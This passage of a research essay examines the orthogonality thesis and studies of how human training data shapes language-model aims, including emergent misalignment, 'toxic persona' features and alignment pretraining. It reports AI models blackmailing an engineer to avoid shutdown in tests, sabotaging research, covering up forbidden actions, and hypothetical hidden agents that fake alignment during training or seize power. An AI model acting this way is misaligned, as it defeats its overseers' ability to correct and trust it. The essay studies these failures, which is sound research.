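where $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ is the value the planner gives that outcome. Suppose a program that plans for a farm forecasts that draining a marsh would yield 900 tonnes of wheat a year and leave 5 pairs of herons, while keeping the marsh would yield 400 tonnes and leave 60 pairs. If $U$ counts wheat, the program drains the marsh, and if $U$ counts herons, it doesn't. Most of the skill lies in the forecasts, which are the same in both cases.

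Armstrong notes that the thesis is trivially true for an AI with this design, because its developers could replace $U$ with any other function. But nobody writes a separate $U$ into a neural network, and people don't have one either. The argument therefore has to be extended to minds in which abilities and aims are mixed.

*Orthogonality*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues for the thesis using the example of titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will learn to make them well, and won't stop just because cubes are boring. The first premise is that a capable mind could calculate how to make many cubes if it had a reason to. The second is that those calculations don't depend on what the reason is. It follows that another mind could let the same calculations steer its actions directly, without a further reason such as feeding a family. Such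 a mind could get top marks in an ethics exam because it could calculate what people consider right, but those calculations wouldn't determine what it did.

One might doubt the second premise because a person's other values may contribute to their competence. Curiosity, for instance, leads people to knowledge that later turns out to be useful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that Yudkowsky and others edited, answers that a good planner would do research anyway, to get more paperclips later. If an outsider can see that curiosity would lead to more paperclips, an agent at least as intelligent can see it too. This answer works for an agent that already plans extremely well, but it doesn't show that a learning process could produce such an agent without making it curious along the way.

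Another worry is that intelligence would lead to beliefs about what is good, which would then create motives. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, beliefs about what is good would not create motives by themselves.

Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate people, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also be so unlike a person that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Any one of these possibilities would be enough for the thesis to hold, though Bostrom does little to show that such agents could exist.

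Armstrong asks what someone who rejects the thesis must accept. If no highly intelligent agent could have some goal $G$, then a society determined to build one with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No system of rewards could train such an agent, and no course of evolution could produce one. The society couldn't even pursue $G$ effectively itself, which Armstrong finds especially hard to reconcile with human nature. These consequences all follow from denying the thesis, so they show how much a person who denies it must accept, but they aren't independent evidence against the denial.

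Armstrong also describes how one might build such an agent from an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Someone connects the Oracle to a program of ordinary ability that has goal $G$. The program queries the Oracle about what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that best serves $G$. Together, the two make up a superintelligent agent with goal $G$. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or at least not one that would answer every questioner.

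The thesis could fail in two ways for the AI systems people build. One is what Armstrong calls convergence, in which every superintelligence people made would end up with one of a few goals, whatever its makers wanted. He considers this very unlikely, because makers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail. The other is incompleteness, in which large classes of goals would be out of reach. Armstrong finds this more plausible, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build.

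### Possible, easy or likely

These arguments support the claim that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist. People often confuse this with two stronger claims. One is that giving such an agent one goal rather than another makes it no harder to build, unless the goal itself is harder to pursue. The other is that ability and goals are unrelated in the systems people actually build.

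The Arbital article calls the claim about difficulty the strong form of the thesis, and sums it up as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." A goal is tractable if an agent could make progress on it with a realistic amount of computing. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid. But if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would know how to start making them. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people working for the money. It wouldn't need a flaw in its reasoning that kept it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

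Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, expresses the strong form in terms of the length of the computer code an agent would need:

$$\text{length(agent)} \approx \text{length(intelligence)} + \text{length(goal)} + \text{constant}$$

If combining some goals with high intelligence took a lot of extra code, the strong form would be false, but agents with those goals could still exist.

Versions of the thesis also differ in how much ability an agent may lose before the thesis counts as false. In the discussion below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap must shrink to nothing as agents become more capable. He considers 99% confidence in the thesis much too high, and thinks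 that its failure would probably be bad news. For example, agents that only want to expand their own influence might have a fundamental advantage. In that case, human values would be more likely to lose out than the goal of making paperclips.

The claim that goals and ability are unrelated in practice is about frequencies. It would mean that

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{high ability}) = P(\text{goal})$$

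so that learning how capable a system is would give no information about what it wants. The thesis doesn't imply this. A professional basketball player can be 1.7 metres tall, and a few have been, but most are much taller.

Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice. He also expects a simple goal such as counting sand to be easier to build in than human values, which makes some goals more likely than others. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* page, every method of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training favours strange and unintended preferences, but they present this as a separate argument from the orthogonality thesis.

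The name adds to the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Some then reason that since most conceivable goals leave no room for human beings, a superintelligent AI would almost certainly have such a goal. This would follow if developers drew goals at random from all the conceivable ones, but training doesn't work that way. The thesis would still be true if 100 capable systems trained on human text all cared about people, as long as somebody could have built an equally capable system that didn't.

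### Is learning from human data a kind of inheritance?

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would pursue. If its designers can reliably give it the goal they choose, their intentions are a good guide. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, are also predictable because they help with almost any final goal. Finally, a digital mind made directly from a human template inherits some of that person's motives.

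Bostrom's example of inheritance is whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of one person's brain on a computer. A copy of a developer who hates careless code would presumably hate it too, since the copy would contain whatever produced that feeling. It might keep the feeling even if somebody later made it far more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution, because the copying or later changes could corrupt the original motives.

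Pretraining uses only the text and images people made, not their brains. An emulation of the developer who fixed the 29 February crash would have the developer's pride in the work and wish to get home by six, and would act on both in situations that nobody had recorded. A model trained on the developer's patches and messages only has to reproduce what those motives led the developer to write. It might represent the motives, or it might learn habits that fit the same patches and messages but lead to different behaviour in a new situation, as happened with Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent.

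An emulation also has one person's motives already connected to its actions, whereas a base model can write like many different people, depending on the prompt.

Part of Bostrom's reasoning about inheritance applies to pretraining, although pretraining isn't inheritance in his sense. If a system learned its behaviour from human behaviour, it is more likely to pursue something that people have wanted than to count grains of sand. This prediction is weaker than it would be for a brain emulation, and fine-tuning and RL weaken it further because they change the model after it has learned from people.

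An AI that inherited human goals perfectly might still not have good ones. Armstrong uses the variety of human motives as evidence for the thesis, since people have included saints, firefighters, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public executions. A faithful copy of any of these people would share that person's aims. Inheritance makes an obsession with paperclips unlikely, but cruelty and the desire for power are human traits too, so an AI could inherit them.

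### Would a more intelligent agent reject a bad goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, but object to its use in the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. That argument also assumes an AI that surpasses people in virtually every field and escapes human control. Müller and Cannon think such an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing.

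Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. In the usual scenario, the program realises that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it can't win if someone turns it off, so it is already reasoning about things beyond the board. They ask why it should be able to think of bribery but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled line between the two kinds of thought.

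Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence leads it to conclude that it isn't. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then keeping a promise is often not better.

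Häggström thinks an agent can reconsider its final goal through purely instrumental reasoning. He imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser, and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximiser rewrites itself to care about ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser accepts because this leads to more paperclips than refusing.

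Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Häggström suggests that this happens partly because people don't know exactly what they want. If so, the human example is weak evidence about an agent with one definite final goal. But a trained model may also lack a definite goal. A model that had learned a mixture of habits with no single aim would have no fixed standard for defending them, and reflection might well change what it pursued. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect such changes to be improvements.

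"Better" could also mean objectively better. According to Häggström, the objection then requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but accepts that, if they were, they would defeat most of his own case.

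Defenders of the thesis often answer by imagining how a paperclip maximiser would compare its goal with another one. It would judge both by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular. The argument assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind, which is what the objector denies.

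Bostrom's answer avoids the circularity. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be superb at prediction and planning, like Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The objector would have to show that no agent can plan well without that faculty. Refusing to call such an agent intelligent wouldn't make it any less powerful, as the Arbital article points out.

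Moral truth would not necessarily protect people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which the moral truth is that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A superintelligent AI that acted on this would have reason to turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever experiences pleasure most efficiently.

Häggström also describes an intermediate case, which he credits to Armstrong. As an AI reflects, its goals might drift towards one of several stable end points, depending on where they started. Developers would then have less freedom than the thesis suggests, but the starting goals they chose would still matter.

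### Values that shift with intelligence

Taylor agrees that greater intelligence won't lead every agent to the same goal, but she rejects the strong form of the thesis. She calls the relation between intelligence and values "oblique" because she expects values to change as intelligence grows, but not to converge.

One of Taylor's arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three fewer pennies. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such losses and remove the inconsistency, so its preferences aren't independent of its intelligence. But consistency still allows very different goals. One agent can want paperclips as consistently as another wants people to flourish, and Taylor herself uses this to argue against convergence on a single goal.

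Another argument is that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Write $P(w)$ for the probability that an agent gives to a possible state of the world $w$, and $U(a,w)$ for how much it values taking action $a$ in that state. Its choices depend only on the product of the two, and for any other probabilities $P'(w)$ that are never zero,

$$P(w)\,U(a,w) = P'(w)\times\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}\,U(a,w)$$

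For example, one person thinks the chance of rain is 1/4, and values carrying an umbrella at 8 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. The expected benefit is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Another thinks the chance is 1/2 and uses values of 4 and −3, which also gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Both take the umbrella, and no one could tell from their choices which of them has which beliefs. Since learning changes beliefs, Taylor doubts that one can identify a separate part, called values, that learning doesn't change. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what an agent will do, however, because the two people act alike.

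Her argument from concepts matters more in practice. People state what they want in terms of the things they believe exist, and those beliefs can change as they learn more about the world. Someone who cares about remaining the same person may think this depends on keeping the same atoms, then learn some physics and philosophy and stop caring about atoms. Taylor expects something similar to happen with the concept of a paperclip, which is useful at about the human level of understanding but would seem less natural to a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts. This makes the strong form doubtful, though a paperclip maximiser could still exist if it found a workable translation.

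Taylor guesses that values follow intelligence quite closely, though she admits it isn't clear exactly what her guess measures. In a comment, Wei Dai replies that as long as superintelligent agents can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of those values, giving AI the right goals is as important as ever.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it predicts that agents that improve themselves and compete with one another will come to value intelligence itself. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changes, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals without these burdens would gain on it.

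Even a small burden could matter if the competition lasted long enough. If the paperclip maximiser's growth factor were 1% smaller than its rival's in each round, its size relative to the rival would fall to $0.99^n$ of its initial value after $n$ rounds, which is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But the essay doesn't estimate the actual burden, which could be close to zero. A paperclip maximiser could also increase its intelligence in order to make more paperclips, and the competition would favour it as long as it did so as effectively as its rivals. One commenter adds that competition doesn't always favour intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it.

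The essay treats as its strongest objection the possibility that one agent wins early and then suppresses all competition. It replies that staying in control would itself require a great deal of intelligence. That may be true, but an agent without rivals could survive without being perfectly efficient, so it might keep a goal that makes it less efficient. Even if the essay's prediction is correct, it doesn't contradict Bostrom, because it is about which agents would win a competition, and he claims only that other agents are possible.

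### Does intelligence need values to narrow its search?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb values and knowledge together from human text. The argument begins with the number of options any planner faces. Chess, with about 30 possible moves in each position and 60 turns in a game, has about $30^{60}$, or $4\times10^{88}$, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

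Heylighen argues that values solve this problem for living things. An animal looks for food and danger and ignores most of the background. A language model acquires a similar filter by learning which continuations people would find plausible, and these usually respect common moral norms. If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would propose wire and machinery, and using human flesh wouldn't come up. Heylighen argues that if developers instead forced it to judge every step only by the number of paperclips, it would lose this filter and face an endless task. To remove all obstacles, for example, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and so on.

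An intelligent system does need some way to narrow its search, but the game-playing programs show that this filter doesn't have to include human morality. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played well without searching through later moves, and AlphaGo Zero, whose only aim was winning, learned which moves to consider. Heylighen could reply that board games are closed worlds whose rules of thumb don't carry over to open-ended problems. That is a fair point about where a general sense of relevance comes from, and human text may be its best source. But an agent can pursue a single goal without finding the best possible plan, just as a factory manager can run a factory without listing every conceivable obstacle.

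Knowing what is relevant to a purpose is also different from sharing the purpose. A detective, for example, knows which details would matter to a poisoner. Crime novels, court reports and military histories are full of criminal plans, though Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the texts models learn from contain such plans. A model that predicts novels, reports and histories like these well has to represent what would help a murder or an invasion succeed.

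Heylighen himself writes that developers must teach models to refuse requests for bomb instructions, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss. Neither danger would arise if a model's knowledge came with values that kept it from using that knowledge badly. His evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models trained on human text tend to give answers most people would accept when nothing in the prompt or in later training pushes them toward other answers. That would be a real correlation between how a system learned and what it does, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

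## How human data shapes what a model pursues

A model will predict a landlord's letter about unpaid rent better if it represents what the landlord wants. Because a model learns people's aims along with their solutions during pretraining, later training can make some of those aims more likely to appear in its behavior.

### A base model as a mixture of writers

Suppose several types of writer produced the pretraining data. Type $i$ wrote a share $w_i$ of it. A writer of this type would produce a passage $c$ with probability $P_i(c)$, and would continue it with the text $y$ with probability $P_i(y\mid c)$. An ideal predictor that doesn't know who wrote the passage gives the continuation a probability of

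$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_i w_i(c)\,P_i(y\mid c),\qquad w_i(c)=\frac{w_i\,P_i(c)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(c)}$$

The weight $w_i(c)$ is the probability that a writer of type $i$ produced the passage, given its contents. As a network became very good at its task, its predictions would approach those calculated with these weights, even though it doesn't contain a list of writers.

For example, suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and plant security holes on purpose. A program by a malicious programmer is insecure 90% of the time, and a program by an ordinary programmer 5% of the time. After the predictor sees one insecure program, the malicious writer's weight is

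$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.05}\approx 15\%$$

Each further insecure program by the same writer multiplies the odds by 18, so the weight rises to 77% after two programs and 98% after three.

This affects predictions on subjects that have nothing to do with programming. Suppose the malicious writer would answer a question about a noisy neighbour cruelly half the time, and the ordinary writer once in a thousand times. Before it is given any programs, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6% to a cruel answer. After three insecure programs, it assigns 49%, although none of the programs mentioned neighbours.

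The result depends on who else could have written the programs and on what was requested. If 10% of programmers are careless, and half of their programs are insecure, then after three insecure programs the careless writer has a weight of 63% and the malicious one 37%. If a teacher asks for an insecure program to show to a class, an ordinary programmer will supply one as readily as a malicious one, so the program is no evidence of malice and the malicious writer's weight stays at 1%.

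A prompt shifts the probabilities a model assigns to possible writers for one conversation. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect on every conversation by changing the probabilities the model starts with. Bayesian updating is only an analogy for fine-tuning, because training adjusts the network in small steps and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss the strict version, in which fine-tuning simply updates the model's beliefs about who is writing, and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

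Marks and colleagues developed their own, looser account at Anthropic. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, called personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers users. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They allow that post-training can also teach new abilities, and that the Assistant may still vary from one conversation to another.

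### Bad advice about cars

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues things its developers or users would not want. They use the term "emergent misalignment" when bad behaviour spreads from a narrow example in training to unrelated situations. The mixture model predicts this spread, but so do other explanations. Insecure code might have some special effect, or the fine-tuning might have undone the model's safety training.

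Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested both possibilities in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any one of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

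The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so undoing that training can't fully explain it. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps partly because obviously wrong advice also led to more absurd answers, which were graded as incoherent rather than malicious.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. As Ord's count of bits showed, a reward carries very little information, too little to describe a malicious character from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has. The written reasoning is consistent with this. The original o3-mini's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the reasoning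 of models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

According to Marks and colleagues, the same thing happens with harmless examples. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. They also report that fine-tuning on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, as with the teacher in the programming example. This is hard to explain if the code itself causes the misalignment, since the code is essentially the same.

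### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They built it from the model's activity on pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and artificially strengthened each one to test its effect. Ten of them strongly influenced misalignment.

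The "toxic persona" feature was the most influential. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, all with public weights. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening single features could raise the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

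*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the part of the network's activity associated with a villainous character before any harmful fine-tuning, and compares the effects of changing it with those of changing a random part of the same size. This is better evidence that the character was there first and helped to cause the later behaviour than finding a villain in a model that is already misaligned, where researchers might find one because they were looking for it.

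Harmful fine-tuning might both shift weight between characters and damage the model's ability to keep them distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls this damage collapse of the persona model. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while a second training objective preserves the answers it gives when playing each of many characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, a shift in weight would be enough to explain emergent misalignment.

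The speed of recovery suggests that training on insecure code shifts weight between characters. A network whose ability to represent good characters had been badly damaged would presumably take longer to recover. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In the programming example, three secure programs in a row would reduce the malicious writer's weight from 98% to about 6%.

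Heylighen's point that language models absorb human values therefore holds for bad values too. The data includes the aims of real and fictional swindlers and torturers, and a few thousand examples of bad advice can be enough to make a model express those aims.

### Stories about AI

When a prompt identifies a model as an AI assistant, the characters that fit best include the AIs in its training data, many of which come from fiction and behave badly. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, whereas stories about dangerous AI often mention it. Because their opening words required a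 secret goal, the example indicates that the model draws on such stories to portray a character with one, but it gives no reason to think that Claude secretly has this goal.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents to remove most discussion of AI. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

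The researchers then gave the base models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
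|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples make a model worse, especially since the other questions showed no change. The fall to 9% and 6% is much stronger evidence that good examples make a model better. Good examples also helped more than removing discussion of AI did. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI gets no examples of such decisions.

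All four models then received the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a model that represents bad behaviour clearly can learn more easily to avoid it. Training on text about well-behaved AIs lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points and did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

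Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two described actions is very different from acting, and that they used small models and no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems then taught all three to reason. None of them received safety training.

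On the questions from the earlier study, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but closer together. In more realistic conversations, it made no consistent difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly, and both copies did as well as or better than the one that had read neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did best. In tasks where the models acted as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety may make the subject more prominent for a model, however the AIs in the documents behave. The study used a fairly small amount of text from one source, so other documents might work better. Still, the result shows that a model can learn how AIs behave in a certain kind of story without behaving that way elsewhere.

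### The same examples with different reasons

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained how the model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes one of their experiments, in which two models were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. Before that, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first model leaned towards pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred affordable products in fields such as art and fashion.

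In the mixture model, a patriot and a bargain hunter would both choose the cream cheese, so the examples can't distinguish between them. The documents had already made one of them more likely, and the examples didn't change that. Shah and colleagues' agents learned unintended goals because two aims fitted the same training. Here the researchers used the same kind of ambiguity to choose which aim the model would pursue in new situations.

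In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied related methods to a more serious problem. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour, but came to believe that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it was ordinary conversation, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent that could read and send emails. They suggest that, without relevant training, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

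To reduce misbehaviour, researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for refusing lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1%.

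Three million tokens of conversations that looked nothing like the tests worked as well as 85 million tokens of the AI refusing temptations. In the smaller set, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate was 19%.

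The model trained to give advice did best on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour than the tests. Training on refused temptations improved the test scores without a comparable improvement on the audit, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the two models equally safe.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, many of which involved nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. This is more encouraging than OpenAI's result, but the two teams used different documents, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct its documents described, while OpenAI's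 taught only reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious about alignment training in general. He writes that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

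The mixture model can account for narrow effects as well as broad ones. A network can represent characters that behave well only in certain situations, like an employee who is honest only when the manager is in the room. If every training example shows good behaviour in a conversation, the examples fit a character who behaves well only in conversations just as well as one who behaves well everywhere. Explanations of why an action is right may help because they fit fewer characters than the action alone does, though Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

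### Would a good imitator of people be safe?

If imitation makes a model resemble the people it learned from, a system that only imitates people might be safer than one that learns in other ways. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system of this kind would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards accurate imitation.

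Cohen and Hutter devote much of their paper to answering arguments that something inside the imitator could take over. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that a system that can imitate people making plans must be able to plan, and that this ability might be used to control people. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal and a set of available actions. To predict a businesswoman's next email, the network may work out which emails would help her buy a factory. This calculation produces numbers in the computer's memory, but doesn't send the emails or buy the factory. Cohen and Hutter also argue that people don't plan by considering every possible use of the world's resources, so an imitator doesn't need to either.

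In another argument, which they adapt from work by Hubinger and others, the network comes to contain an agent with its own aims. The agent imitates people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job would be to pass on that part's answer, which is too simple a job to need an agent. Training would therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler or use its part of the network for something more useful. They also doubt that the agent would know about the world beyond training, since modelling how its choices affect that world wouldn't help it predict anything.

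These replies make a hidden agent look unlikely in a system that has only learned to predict people. They don't strictly rule one out, because they depend on which of several equally predictive networks training produces. The simple argument also has a gap, because no human has had the opportunities that a very capable AI might have, such as running a million copies of itself, and so the training data contains no examples of what people would do with them. The imitator would have to extrapolate, and people with unusual power over others have often used it badly.

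Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that continues a story in which an AI takes over the world. They argue that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's story wouldn't contain a plan that worked. This is reasonable for an exact imitator of one author, but a model that combines the knowledge of many writers can sometimes do what none of them could. Lesser crimes also don't require an extraordinary plan. For example, any competent thriller writer could write the one email needed to blackmail an engineer.

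Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only extinction, so an imitator could still cheat and bully as people do. The conclusion also doesn't apply directly to the leading commercial models, because they go through reinforcement learning as well. Cohen and Hutter worry about some other kinds of AI, and they point out that a reinforcement learner chooses actions for the reward they bring, even if it understands perfectly what people want.

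### Playing a character and sharing its aims

A model that can play many characters does not necessarily share the aims of any of them, just as a novelist does not necessarily share the aims of a murderer in the novel. This is a serious objection to treating the Assistant's apparent goals as those of the whole system. If another part of the network controlled when the model played the Assistant, the Assistant's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the system would behave in a new situation.

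Marks and colleagues set out several possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an alien creature wearing a mask. It has its own goals, plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and could stop playing it. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation. All the goals belong to the simulated characters, and the model doesn't use the characters to pursue goals of its own.

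An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users in conversation, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then steer towards long conversations, even though none of its characters had that aim.

The evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Base models behave this way, whereas an alien creature with steady aims would presumably have shown some sign of those aims.

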